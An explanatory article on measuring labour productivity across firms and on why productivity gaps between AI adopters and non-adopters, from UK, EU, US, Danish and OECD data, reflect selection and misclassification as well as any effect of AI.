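# AI adoption and labour productivity across firms: what comparisons of adopters and non-adopters can and cannot show

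## How output per worker and AI use are measured across firms

Labour productivity is output divided by the labour used to produce it. Economists use it to compare countries, industries and firms, and since the late 2010s they have also used it to compare firms that use artificial intelligence (adopters) with firms that do not. Adopters tend to produce more per worker. AI may have raised their productivity, but productive firms may also have adopted AI sooner, a problem known as selection. Most of the relevant firm data describe 2017 to 2023, before generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) spread widely through business.

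Comparing AI adopters with non-adopters requires knowing each firm's output per worker and whether it uses AI. Researchers measure both in several ways, and the choice of measure can change the result.

### Output per worker

The simplest measure is turnover per worker, a firm's sales in a year divided by the number of people it employs. Almost every firm can supply both numbers. But sales include the value of the goods and services the firm bought from others. A wholesaler with ten staff that buys goods for £9m and sells them for £10m has a turnover of £1m per worker, although it added only £100,000 of value per worker.

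Value added corrects for this by subtracting the goods and services a firm buys in from its turnover. Most official statistics on firms use value added per worker. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculates an approximate version from the turnover and purchases that businesses report in its Annual Business Survey.

The table below shows how the two measures can differ for an invented firm with a turnover of £10m, purchases of £6m and 50 workers. In the second column, the firm outsources 10 of its jobs to a supplier that charges £0.5m a year. In the third, it keeps all 50 workers and raises its prices by 5%, and its customers buy as much as before.

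| | At the start | Outsources 10 jobs | Raises prices 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover | £10.0m | £10.0m | £10.5m |
| Purchases | £6.0m | £6.5m | £6.0m |
| Value added | £4.0m | £3.5m | £4.5m |
| Workers | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Turnover per worker | £200,000 | £250,000 | £210,000 |
| Value added per worker | £80,000 | £87,500 | £90,000 |

Suppose a firm's workers account for an average of £80,000 of value added each, and it contracts out a fifth of its jobs to a supplier that charges £50,000 per job. If turnover stays the same, turnover per worker rises by 25% and value added per worker by 9%, though nobody works any faster. Value added per worker rises because the supplier charges less than the £80,000 average; at £80,000 per job it would not change. Using value added therefore removes most of the distortion, but a firm can still raise its average by contracting out its cheapest work. If the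 firm also adopted AI that year, its accounts would not show how much of the rise came from each change.

The price rise does the opposite, raising turnover per worker by 5% and value added per worker by 12.5%, because purchases stay the same. Statisticians adjust for inflation, but an industry-wide price index does not remove a single firm's price rises. The ONS estimated markups, the ratio of a firm's price to the cost of producing one more unit, for UK firms from 1997 to 2023. Markups rose with value added per worker up to about £300,000, and 94% of firms have less than £150,000 per worker. The estimate tracks changes within each firm, so the pattern does not merely reflect differences between industries. It does not show which way the influence runs, because a firm with the power to charge more will look more productive, and a firm that becomes more efficient without cutting its prices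 will also have a higher markup.

Capital is another reason the ratio can rise. Workers with better machines, buildings or software produce more each, whatever their skill or effort. Total factor productivity tries to allow for this by comparing output with labour and capital together. In the usual textbook formula,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is value added, K is capital, L is labour, α is the weight on capital and A is total factor productivity. Dividing both sides by L gives

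Y/L = A × (K/L)^α

If α is one third, a firm that doubles its capital per worker raises its value added per worker by about 26% with no change in A. But A is whatever the formula leaves over, so it includes the effects of better methods and better managers as well as higher prices and any capital the accounts missed. The accounts are especially likely to miss software and data.

Output per worker also doesn't account for hours worked. If the 50 workers cut their week from 40 hours to 36 and output stays the same, output per hour rises by 11% but output per worker does not change. National comparisons generally use output per hour. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grew by 85% in the United States and 29% in Europe between 1995 and 2025. Data on single firms often include only a headcount, which makes a firm with many part-time staff look less productive than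 it is. If AI lets people do the same work in fewer hours, a study of output per worker will also miss that gain.

AI spending also affects these ratios in different ways. A subscription to an AI service normally counts as a purchase, so it lowers value added but not turnover. A free chatbot costs the firm nothing, while a firm that builds its own system has to employ engineers, who count as workers in the ratios.

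### Percentiles and the spread of productivity

When firms are ranked by output per worker, the median firm is the one in the middle. The firm at the 90th percentile ranks above 90% of the others, and the firm at the 10th percentile ranks above 10%. The two ends of the ranking are called the tails. Researchers report percentiles as well as means because a few extremely productive firms can raise the mean a lot. Among UK firms in the ONS data for 2023, median value added per worker was £31,000, while the mean was £51,500.

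Those two figures count every firm equally. When the ONS weights firms by the number of people they employ, the median rises to £39,500 and the mean to £63,000. For example, if nine firms with ten workers each produce £30,000 per worker, and one firm with 200 workers produces £60,000 per worker, the median firm produces £30,000 per worker but the median worker is in a firm that produces £60,000. Studies that weight by employment therefore describe where people work, while unweighted studies mostly describe small businesses.

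Productivity varies widely across firms on either measure. In 2023 the employment-weighted 90th percentile was around £138,000 per worker, 3.5 times the median. The ratio averaged 2.9 before the 2008 financial crisis. Part of the spread comes from what firms do, since a business with expensive equipment normally has more value added per worker than a restaurant. Firms in the same trade also differ in scale, management and pricing, and some are surveyed in a bad year.

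A gap of 10% or 20% between AI adopters and non-adopters is small compared with this spread in output per worker, so the two groups overlap heavily, and the gap may look different at the median and at the top. The top was also already pulling away from the middle with little contribution from AI. The ONS found that growth between 2008 and 2023 was strongest towards the two ends of the distribution, particularly above the 60th percentile, with little or none around the median. The mean and the median can even move in opposite directions, as in 2023, when the employment-weighted median rose by 2.6% and the mean fell by 1.6%.

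### How researchers record AI use

Most studies classify a firm as an adopter because someone at the firm ticked a box. What the box says matters a great deal.

The EU's annual survey of technology in enterprises covers firms with at least ten employees, about 157,000 of them in 2025. It has asked about AI every year since 2021 except 2022. As Bick and colleagues describe it, the questionnaire goes to a manager responsible for IT and lists specific technologies, such as text mining, speech recognition, machine learning for data analysis and software that generates language or code. A firm that uses any of them counts as an adopter. The list had seven entries until 2025, when Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, added the generation of pictures, video and sound, so a firm that used only an image generator did not count as an adopter until that year.

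In the United States, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey draws on about 1.2 million employers of all sizes and surveys a sixth of them every two weeks. It measures AI use with a single question about the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that, by that definition, 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then changed the wording to cover any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18%. The jump came from the new wording rather than a surge in adoption, because the old question left out marketing, accounts and much of the other office work where firms use AI most. In the EU in 2025, 20% of firms used AI for some purpose, but only 4% used it for production.

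Even the new American question probably gives a lower figure than the EU's broader definition would. Bick and colleagues used the relationship between the two rates across European countries to project what the United States would have reported under the EU definition in early 2025. They got 34%, twice the rate from the reworded American question that November. They attribute the difference partly to the EU survey's list of eight named technologies, which helps respondents recognise things they would not have thought of as AI.

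The UK has two official sources on firms' AI use, both from the ONS. The 2023 Management and Expectations Survey included a general question about AI technologies. Because the survey is mainly about how firms are run, researchers can use it to study AI and management practices together. The Business Insights and Conditions Survey, a voluntary fortnightly survey with a list of technologies, provides more frequent figures. Its June 2026 round received 38,637 responses, a response rate of 26.7%, and excluded finance, agriculture and public services.

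Surveys of senior executives find much higher rates of AI use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. In Germany the rate was 65%, compared with 26% in the 2025 EU survey. Executives may know more about their firms' AI use than the people who fill in government surveys. Bick and colleagues suggest two other reasons. Large firms appear to be over-represented, at least in the American sample. The questionnaire also asks about the executive's own use of AI before the firm's, which may lead respondents to confuse the two.

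Instead of using questionnaires, some researchers search job adverts for skills such as machine learning, or annual reports for mentions of AI. Both sources cover years before the official surveys began and let researchers follow the same firm over time. But job adverts identify firms that build AI systems and miss firms that buy them. That is now a serious gap, since the ONS found in June 2026 that free and bought-in software were the most common ways of getting AI across industries. Only about 2% of the smallest businesses, and 10% of those with 250 or more employees, reported recruiting people with AI skills. Annual reports mostly cover listed companies, which have reasons to talk up their use of AI.

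A yes-or-no answer also groups together firms that use AI to very different degrees. Among UK adopters with ten or more employees, only 10% described their use as extensive. Some firms that answer no have staff who use AI anyway. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of American firms that reported using AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of workers who reported using generative AI for work. Large firms employ a lot of people, which explains some of that difference but probably not all of it.

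Misclassifying firms as AI adopters or non-adopters shrinks the measured productivity gap between the two groups. Suppose 10% of the firms listed as adopters do not use AI, and 30% of those listed as non-adopters do. If these errors are unrelated to productivity, the measured gap will be 60% of the true one (1 − 0.1 − 0.3), so a true gap of £20,000 per worker would be measured as £12,000. Selection, however, usually widens the measured gap, and a researcher who sees only the final figure cannot tell how much each effect has contributed.

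### Adoption rates in 2026

The latest EU-wide rate is for 2025, when 20.0% of firms used AI, up from 8.1% in 2023 and 7.7% in 2021 (data.europa.eu, *Artificial intelligence in Europe*). National offices have since published figures for 2026, and most show a steep rise. Germany's rate rose by 11 percentage points in a year (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026) and Finland's by 17 points (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). Latvia's rose by 6.3 points from a much lower level (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026). INE's *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y comercio electrónico en las empresas* gives the figure for Spain.

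For the United States, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the Census Bureau's national rate of AI use. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) breaks that rate down by firm size, averaging six successive surveys.

| Country | Period | All firms covered | Large firms | Small firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Spring 2026 | 55% | 83% (100+ employees) | n/a | Statistics Finland |
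| Germany | 2026 | 37% | n/a | n/a | Destatis |
| UK | June 2026 | 35% | 49% (250+) | 28% (0–9) | ONS |
| Spain | Early 2026 | 33.6% | n/a | n/a | INE |
| United States | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% | 40.7% (250+) | 23.3% (1–4) | Kent Applied, Willison |
| Latvia | 2026 | 18.5% | 62.9% | 15.3% | Centrālā statistikas pārvalde |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The European and UK headline rates leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, while the American rate includes them. The American series also had another break on 19 October 2026, when the Census Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of artificial intelligence.

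Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones wherever a statistics office publishes adoption by firm size, so adoption rates are higher when weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts US adoption between November 2025 and January 2026 at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. Adoption varies at least as much by industry as by size. In the UK, 58% of information and communication businesses used AI in June 2026, compared with 13% in construction.

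Productivity figures are published later than adoption figures. The ONS series on value added per worker, published in December 2025, stops at 2023, when about 12% of UK firms with ten or more employees used AI. By June 2026, large language models were the most common type of AI in UK firms of that size, ahead of the older machine-learning tools for processing data and images. The adopters in most published comparisons are therefore a smaller, earlier group than today's, and many used different technology.

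## Comparing adopters and non-adopters at the median and in the tails

The simplest way to use these data is to compare the distribution of output per worker among AI adopters with that among non-adopters, which requires only one year of data. Comparing whole distributions can also reveal patterns that an average hides, such as a lead for adopters that appears only among the most productive firms.

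### How the comparison works

A researcher starts by deciding which firms count as adopters, usually from a yes-or-no survey answer, and which other firms to compare them with. The researcher can include or exclude each of three groups from the comparison: firms that tried AI and dropped it, firms that see no use for it, and firms whose respondent did not know.

The sample then needs weights, because statistics offices sample large firms more heavily than small ones and some kinds of firm reply more often than others. A respondent's weight is the number of firms in the economy that it represents. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) links two surveys of Danish firms, from 2023 and 2024, to official registers. The firms that answered had an average of 90 employees before weighting and 38 after, close to the population average of 36.

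The next step is to take the natural logarithm of each firm's output per worker. A few firms produce many times as much per worker as the median firm, so a plot in pounds has a long, thin tail, which taking logs shortens. Logs also turn equal percentage differences into equal distances, so the step from £40,000 to £44,000 is as long as the step from £100,000 to £110,000. A difference of 0.01 in logs (one log point) is approximately 1%.

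The researcher can then draw a smoothed histogram for each group, scaled so that both curves enclose the same area regardless of group size. If each adopter is about 10% more productive than the non-adopter at the same percentile, the adopters' curve has the same shape but lies 10 log points further to the right. If only the most productive adopters are ahead, the curves match except on the right, where the adopters' tail is thicker.

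The gaps between adopters and non-adopters in mean, median and 90th-percentile labour productivity summarise the plot. The median gap compares typical firms, and the 90th-percentile gap compares firms near the top of each group. Firms are ranked within their own group, so the 90th-percentile gap does not measure how much AI changed a top firm's productivity.

A few firms can account for the entire gap in mean productivity between adopters and non-adopters. Suppose 100 non-adopters each produce £40,000 per worker. Of 100 adopters, 95 also produce £40,000 per worker and five produce £200,000. The adopters' mean is £48,000, which is 20% higher. The gap at the median is zero, and so is the gap at the 90th percentile, because the five firms all rank above it. Averaging logs instead of pounds reduces the mean gap to about 8%.

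The same problem occurs in the Danish data. Firms that used AI in 2023 or 2024 averaged DKK 69m in value added and 63 employees in 2022, against DKK 20m and 25 employees for non-adopters. Dividing average value added by average employment gives DKK 1.10m per worker for adopters and DKK 0.78m for non-adopters, a gap of 40%. The same calculation with turnover gives a gap of 95%. Both gaps depend heavily on a few very large companies, since the standard deviation of adopters' turnover is about 16 times its mean. With 1,396 adopters, the standard error of their mean turnover is DKK 143m, on a mean of DKK 323m.

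Medians avoid this difficulty, but gaps in the tails are imprecise for a different reason. In a random sample of n firms, the standard error of the percentile with a share p of firms below it is roughly

√(p(1 − p)/n) ÷ f

where f is the height of the curve at that percentile. The curve is low in the tails, so f is small and the error is large. In the ONS figures for 2023, the 90th percentile was 3.5 times the median, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1 in log productivity if the curve is bell-shaped. With that spread, the 95% margins of error for adopters would be as follows, in log points.

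| Adopters in the sample | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±20 | ±25 | ±34 |
| 650 | ±8 | ±10 | ±13 |
| 1,400 | ±5 | ±7 | ±9 |

The estimated gap between adopters and non-adopters includes the error in both groups' figures, though the non-adopters' error is usually smaller because there are more of them. Survey weights widen the margin of error further. A survey with 100 adopters therefore cannot detect a 20% productivity gap at the 90th percentile, and even 1,400 adopters are barely enough to detect a 10% gap.

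### The UK comparison for 2023

Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, plotted both curves for the UK using the 2023 wave of the ONS's Management and Expectations Survey. The ONS sampled more than 53,000 firms and 27% responded. The survey excludes agriculture, financial services, the public sector and firms with fewer than ten employees. About 10% of respondents used AI.

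The distributions of log labour productivity for adopters and non-adopters look almost identical. Poquiz and Nguyen conclude that productivity was a poor guide to which firms adopted AI at this early stage, and they see little sign of adopters pulling ahead. They leave open whether adoption was too recent, gains take time to appear in firms' data, or there were no gains yet.

Two productivity curves can look alike even when there is a moderate gap between them. If adopters were 10% more productive at every rank, and log productivity had a standard deviation of 1, the curves would overlap by 96%. A randomly chosen adopter would be more productive than a randomly chosen non-adopter only 53% of the time. A 50% gap would reduce the overlap to 84%, which a reader would notice. The UK plot is therefore good evidence against a large gap in 2023 but weak evidence against one of 5% or 10%. About 14,000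 firms responded, of which at most about 1,400 were adopters. The post gives no figures for the gap at the median or the 90th percentile.

The match between adopters and non-adopters is still somewhat surprising. In the UK, large firms adopted AI more often than small ones, and median value added per worker is higher when the ONS weights firms by employment, which suggests that larger firms tend to be more productive. Adopters should therefore look more productive unless something else offsets the effect of size. Poquiz and Nguyen interpret the pattern as a sign that adoption depends more on scale than on productivity.

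They found a clearer difference in spending on bought-in items such as materials, utilities, advertising and outsourcing. AI users' spending clustered around a lower level than non-users', and fewer AI users spent very large amounts. AI may have cut these costs, or firms that already ran lean operations may have adopted it sooner. The authors say their data cannot separate these two explanations.

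Industry could also explain part of it, because service businesses generally buy fewer materials than manufacturers. In *More than Just Plug & Play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied firms from the same survey and found that 26% of AI users were in business services and 15% in manufacturing. Among cloud computing users, who made up three quarters of all the firms, the shares were 17% and 19%.

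Poquiz and Nguyen make no causal claim about AI and productivity or costs, because their data cover a single point in time.

### Adoption rates among the most and least productive firms

Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rank all firms by productivity, divide them into ten equal groups and calculate the share of firms using AI in each. In a 2024 summary, the OECD reported that the adoption rate among the most productive firms was nearly double the rate among the least productive.

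The ratio varies a lot by country. The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025) gives figures for France, Germany and Italy from Calvino and Fontanelli's *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (2023), which applied the same statistical code to official surveys in 11 countries.

A higher adoption rate among the most productive firms and a gap between the productivity curves of adopters and non-adopters describe the same data, so one can be converted into the other. The last two columns of the table, which are not OECD results, make this conversion by assuming bell-shaped curves with a standard deviation of 1 in log productivity, as in the UK figures above.

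| Country and year | Adoption in the top decile compared with the bottom | Equivalent productivity gap | Overlap of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2018 | 40% higher | 10% | 96% |
| Germany, 2018 | 120% higher | 25% | 91% |
| Italy, 2020 | 240% higher | 42% | 86% |

On a plot, the productivity of French adopters and non-adopters would look almost identical, much as it does in the UK. The OECD and UK findings therefore conflict less than they first appear to, at least for France. The Italian and German gaps would be visible, so the difference between those countries and the UK is probably real.

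Differences between the surveys could account for it. The three OECD figures describe 2018 and 2020, before generative AI, while the UK figure describes the first year after ChatGPT's launch. Definitions of AI also vary between national surveys. Alternatively, the UK may be unusual. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, a later OECD working paper (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026), compared turnover per worker among firms of similar size, age and industry. Adopters were significantly ahead in all but four countries, the UK, Japan, Israel and Switzerland.

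Even if the most productive firms are twice as likely to use AI as the least productive, most of them may not use it. For example, if 10% of all firms use AI, and the rate rises steadily from 6.7% in the bottom productivity decile to 13.3% in the top one, then 87% of firms in the top decile are non-adopters. The OECD also cautions that adopters' productivity advantage may not be fully due to AI.

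### Large American companies

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) examined 510 companies from the S&P 500, an index of large US listed firms, from 2016 to 2025. They extracted the paragraphs that mention AI from the companies' mandatory annual reports to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company in each year. A score of 1 means no evidence that the company uses AI, 3 means that AI is part of specific products or processes, and 5 means that it is central to strategy and operations.

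The scores were checked against the Census Bureau's adoption rates, and the correlation between industry averages was 0.76. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Technology companies made up two thirds of these advanced adopters.

The study measured productivity as revenue per employee and found no uniform link with AI use. The table converts its regression coefficients into percentages, comparing companies at each score with companies in the same sector that scored 1. It pools all the years and adjusts only for sector.

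| AI score | Technology companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (exploring) | +20% | +4% |
| 3 (in specific products or processes) | −4% | −11% |
| 4 (in production) | −8% | −5% |
| 5 (deeply integrated) | +32% | −25% |

Among technology companies, the deepest adopters (a score of 5) had much higher revenue per employee than companies with no sign of AI use (a score of 1). In other sectors, the deepest adopters had lower revenue per employee, but this estimate is very uncertain because only 19 non-technology companies scored 5. With all sectors combined, the two patterns nearly cancelled out, and revenue per employee was about 6% lower at companies scoring 5 than at those scoring 1, which is within the margin of error. The average difference between adopters and non-adopters can therefore be close to zero even when the differences within sectors are large.

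Yu and colleagues also compared each company with itself in other years. Outside technology, revenue per employee was about 4% lower when a company had a score of 2 or 3 than when it had a score of 1, a statistically significant difference. At scores of 4 and 5 there was no measurable difference. They suggest several possible reasons for the lack of gains, including poor coordination between IT and other departments, bottlenecks in work done without AI and slow adjustment of staff numbers. They add that outside technology, companies with less productive employees may find AI more attractive. They describe all of these results as correlations.

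The scores are also a noisy measure of AI use, because they depend on what a company chooses to discuss in its report. The restaurant chain Chipotle scored 4 in 2018 and 1 in every year from 2020 to 2024. The company more likely changed what it reported than abandoned AI completely. Apple scored 1 throughout, although its phones have used machine learning for years.

These companies are also far from typical. Their median headcount is 20,000, and a few much larger employers raise the mean to 57,000. Companies with no sign of AI use have revenue of around $570,000 per employee. The results are weak evidence about the smaller firms that make up most of the UK and OECD samples.

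### Which non-adopters to compare with

"Non-adopter" covers firms in quite different positions. Coyle and colleagues linked the 2020 and 2023 survey answers of 7,525 UK firms. The 2023 survey gave firms more options than yes or no when it asked about AI. The second column below shows how the firms answered. The third contains invented figures for output per worker, to illustrate how much the choice of comparison group can matter.

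| Answer about AI in 2023 | Share of firms | Output per worker (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 50.0% | £35,000 |
| Applicable, but not tested or used | 18.5% | £45,000 |
| Tested but not used | 9.2% | £50,000 |
| Used in processes or methods | 8.6% | £50,000 |
| Don't know | 13.6% | n/a |

In these invented figures, the measured advantage of AI users depends on which firms they are compared with. They are 28% more productive than all the firms that gave one of the first three answers, and 11% more productive than the firms that called AI applicable but had not tried it. They are no more productive than the firms that tested AI and did not go on to use it.

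Coyle and colleagues, who studied why firms adopt AI rather than its effect on productivity, compared users only with firms in the "applicable, but not tested or used" group. This ensures that AI is relevant to both groups, since the output of a hotel that has no use for AI is a poor guide to what an accountancy firm would produce without it. But the restriction leaves only about 650 users and 1,400 comparison firms out of 7,525. If log productivity had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the gap would be about 12 log points at the median and 16 at the 90th percentile, before any weighting.

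The narrower comparison group is also biased. Firms that think AI is applicable but have not even tested it may be slow to act in general, which would make users look better by comparison. Leaving out firms that tested AI and did not adopt it is another problem, because some of them probably stopped after finding that it did not help. The remaining users are then the firms for which AI worked, or which at least hoped it would.

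A "not applicable" answer is also the respondent's opinion. In the same sample, 65% of firms said robotics was not applicable to them, but only 8% said so about cloud computing, which firms in almost any industry can use. Generative AI now has similarly widespread uses. Some of the firms that ruled out AI in 2023 had probably not thought of a use for it yet, and a researcher who excludes them would discard valid non-adopters.

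### Which AI the adopters use

The adopter group is just as mixed. Pulito and colleagues separated "core" AI (machine learning, natural language processing, machine vision and voice recognition) from generative AI, which Statistics Denmark added to the survey in 2024. About 31% of Danish firms with at least five employees used core AI, and about 50% used generative AI in the 2024 survey. If the core rate was around 31% in 2024, at least 19% of firms used generative AI but not core AI. A study of core AI would count these firms as non-adopters, and they would make up more than a quarter of that group.

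Firms that use core AI also differ from those that use generative AI. Companies with many graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics were more likely to use core AI, while generative AI was more common where employees had degrees in other subjects. Because education and industry affect output per worker, the productivity gap between adopters and non-adopters would probably differ for the two technologies even if neither affected productivity.

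Adopters also differ in how deeply they use AI. Among Danish firms with core AI, 52% used only one of the four technologies and 6% used all four. Core AI typically requires investment in data systems and expertise, but a firm may count as a user of generative AI because a few employees use ChatGPT.

Many studies do not make these distinctions, or make them in different ways. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of how researchers classify AI, lists several examples. A French study of 2019 covers only predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). A German study of 2018 pools four AI methods into one index. A study of 15 EU countries between 2011 and 2019 identifies firms by their AI patents, so it covers developers but not ordinary users. The OECD's figures for Japan count only machine learning. The productivity gaps in these studies may therefore differ because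 of the technology, the country or the year.

The mix of adopters also changes as adoption spreads. The OECD put the average share of firms using AI in its member countries at 5.6% for 2020 and at 20.2% for 2025 (the latter in OECD, 2026). If the later adopters were closer to average than the early ones, the gap between adopters and non-adopters would have narrowed for that reason alone.

### Firms in the wrong group

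As in the earlier example, putting firms in the wrong group narrows the measured gap. The formula behind that example is easy to derive for a mean gap. Let a be the share of recorded adopters that do not use AI, and b the share of recorded non-adopters that do. Let U be the average productivity of true users and N the average for true non-users. If the errors are unrelated to productivity, then

recorded adopters' average = (1 − a)U + aN

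recorded non-adopters' average = (1 − b)N + bU

Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed gap = (1 − a − b) × (U − N)

or, in words, the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.7, so a true gap of 10% appears as 7%.

The formula applies to averages, including averages of logs, but not exactly to medians and other percentiles. At any level of productivity, misclassification shrinks the difference between the shares of adopters and non-adopters below that level by the same factor as the difference in averages. It therefore moves the two curves closer together along their whole length.

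These errors shrink a gap without eliminating it, unless a and b add up to 1. They could help explain why the UK curves look so similar, but they could have hidden a very large gap only if the survey misclassified a great many firms. For example, if the observed gap in the UK was 3%, and a and b were 0.1 and 0.2, the true gap would be only 4.3%.

The size of b is the main uncertainty. In the Danish surveys, 23% of firms did not know whether they used core AI, and Pulito and colleagues counted them as non-adopters, which they acknowledge may weaken their estimates. Another 46% answered no, so the "don't know" firms make up a third of the comparison group. If half of them used AI, b would be about 0.17 and a 10% gap would appear as 8.3%. If all of them did, b would be 0.33 and the gap would appear as 6.7%.

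Surveys of executives suggest that the problem could be much worse. Yotzov and colleagues found an adoption rate of 65% in Germany, compared with the EU survey's 26%. The samples are not comparable, but if the 65% rate were correct for all firms, and every firm recorded as an adopter really was one, then 39 of the 74 firms in every 100 that the EU survey recorded as non-adopters would be using AI. In that case b would be 0.53, and the observed gap would be less than half of the true one.

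The formula fails when errors in recording AI use are related to productivity, and the bias can then go either way. Suppose that non-users produce £40,000 per worker and recorded users £44,000, but that a fifth of the recorded non-adopters are unrecorded users that produce £50,000. The recorded non-adopters then average £42,000, and the measured gap is £2,000, although every user is at least £4,000 ahead of the non-users. The opposite can happen when successful firms exaggerate their use of AI. If real users and non-users both produce £40,000, but a tenth of recorded adopters are firms that produce £60,000 and only claim to use AI, the adopters' average rises to £42,000. The measured gap is then 5%, although AI users have no advantage.

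## Why a gap between the two groups is not the effect of AI

The effect of AI on a firm's productivity is the difference between its output per worker with AI and what it would have been without AI. The gap between adopters and non-adopters compares different firms, so it would not show this effect even if a survey classified every firm correctly and measured output per worker exactly.

### The effect and the gap

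The effect of AI on a firm's output per worker in a given year is Y₁ − Y₀, where Y₁ is its output per worker if it uses AI and Y₀ is its output per worker if it does not, with everything else about the firm and its market unchanged. Only one of the two can be observed. If an accountancy firm used AI in 2023 and produced £70,000 per worker, its Y₁ is £70,000 and its Y₀ is unknown. Its 2021 accounts do not show what it would have produced in 2023 without AI, because prices, staff and customers changed in the meantime.

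Researchers work with averages instead. A survey gives them the average Y₁ of the adopters and the average Y₀ of the non-adopters, so

gap = average Y₁ of adopters − average Y₀ of non-adopters

Adding and subtracting the average Y₀ of adopters gives

gap = (average Y₁ of adopters − average Y₀ of adopters) + (average Y₀ of adopters − average Y₀ of non-adopters)

The first bracket is the average effect of AI on the firms that adopted it. The second is selection, the difference in productivity that would have existed between the two groups without AI. The equation is exact and holds for any data, in pounds or in logs. But both brackets contain the average Y₀ of adopters, which no survey can record, so a researcher can observe their sum but cannot separate them. A gap of 10% could be an effect of 10% and no selection, no effect and selection of 10%, or an effect of −5% and selection of 15%.

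A larger sample narrows the margin of error around the gap, but it does not make it possible to separate the two parts of the gap, the effect of AI and selection.

Even a perfect estimate of the first bracket gives AI's effect only on the firms that adopted it. Firms tend to adopt AI when they expect to benefit from it, so the others would probably gain less. If 20% of firms adopt and gain 8%, and the other 80% would gain 2%, the average effect of adoption across all firms is 3.2%. Applying the adopters' 8% to all firms would overstate the gain by a factor of 2.5.

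### An example in which AI does nothing

Suppose 100 software firms each produce £120,000 per worker and 100 hospitality firms each produce £40,000. Half the software firms and 5% of the hospitality firms use AI, and it has no effect on any firm's productivity.

The 55 adopters (50 software firms and five hospitality firms) average £112,700 per worker. The 145 non-adopters (50 software firms and 95 hospitality firms) average £67,600, so adopters are 67% ahead. The medians are further apart, at £120,000 and £40,000, because the middle adopter is a software firm and the middle non-adopter is a hospitality firm.

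The next table keeps the same firms but lets AI change the adopters' productivity.

| True effect of AI on adopters | Adopters' mean | Non-adopters' mean | Gap in means | Gap in medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | £101,500 | £67,600 | 50% | 170% |
| None | £112,700 | £67,600 | 67% | 200% |
| +10% | £124,000 | £67,600 | 83% | 230% |

Adopters look much more productive than non-adopters even when AI lowers their productivity. In the last row, where AI raises productivity, its effect accounts for £11,300 of the £56,400 gap, or a fifth.

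Comparing software firms only with software firms, and hotels only with hotels, would correctly show no gap in the middle row. But real firms differ in many other ways, and official surveys record only a few of them.

### Why a gap at the median is not the effect on the median firm

Comparing the two groups at the median or the 90th percentile has another problem, which remains even if the groups would have been identical without AI. Suppose three firms produce £40,000, £60,000 and £100,000 per worker without AI, and £90,000, £60,000 and £100,000 with it.

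| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 40 | 90 | +50 |
| Firm B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Firm C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Lowest of the three | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Median | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Mean | 66.7 | 83.3 | +16.7 |

The median rises by 30, although firm B, which was in the middle, gained nothing. Firm A gained 50 and overtook firm B. The mean does not have this problem, because the change in the mean always equals the mean of the changes.

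The change at a percentile equals the effect on the firm at that percentile only if firms keep their rank, meaning that the weakest firm without AI is also the weakest with it, and so on up the ranking. Under that assumption, the same numbers would mean instead that firm A went from 40 to 60 and firm B from 60 to 90. The two lists alone (40, 60, 100 without AI and 60, 90, 100 with it) don't show whether firms kept their rank. The assumption is also strong, because a tool that helps weak firms most can change the order.

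Even if firms keep their rank, selection can still produce a gap between adopters and non-adopters. Like the mean gap, the gap at any percentile is the sum of the change AI made to the adopters' distribution and the difference that would exist between the groups without AI. In the example with software and hospitality firms, the whole £80,000 gap at the median is selection. So a 15% gap at the 90th percentile shows that AI raised the productivity of top firms by 15% only if the adopters' distribution matched the non-adopters' before AI and firms kept their places in it.

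### Productive firms may adopt first

Some costs of adopting AI, such as preparing data, choosing a supplier and checking the legal position, depend little on a firm's size or output. More productive firms can afford these costs more easily and may therefore adopt sooner. Productivity then causes AI use, which economists call reverse causation, and a comparison at one point in time would show the same gap as if AI use had raised productivity.

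The same problem arises in comparisons of exporting firms with firms that sell only at home. Exporters are larger and use more capital per worker, but these differences alone don't show that exporting improves a firm. Bernard and Jensen (1997), in *Exceptional Exporter Performance*, found that future exporters were already ahead before they started to export, in both the level and the growth of most measures of success. Once they were exporting, their employment grew faster than other firms' and they were more likely to survive, but their productivity and wages did not grow faster, particularly over longer periods. Several later reviews, summarised in *The Effects of Exporting on Labour* (2017), confirm that future exporters were more productive before they entered foreign markets.

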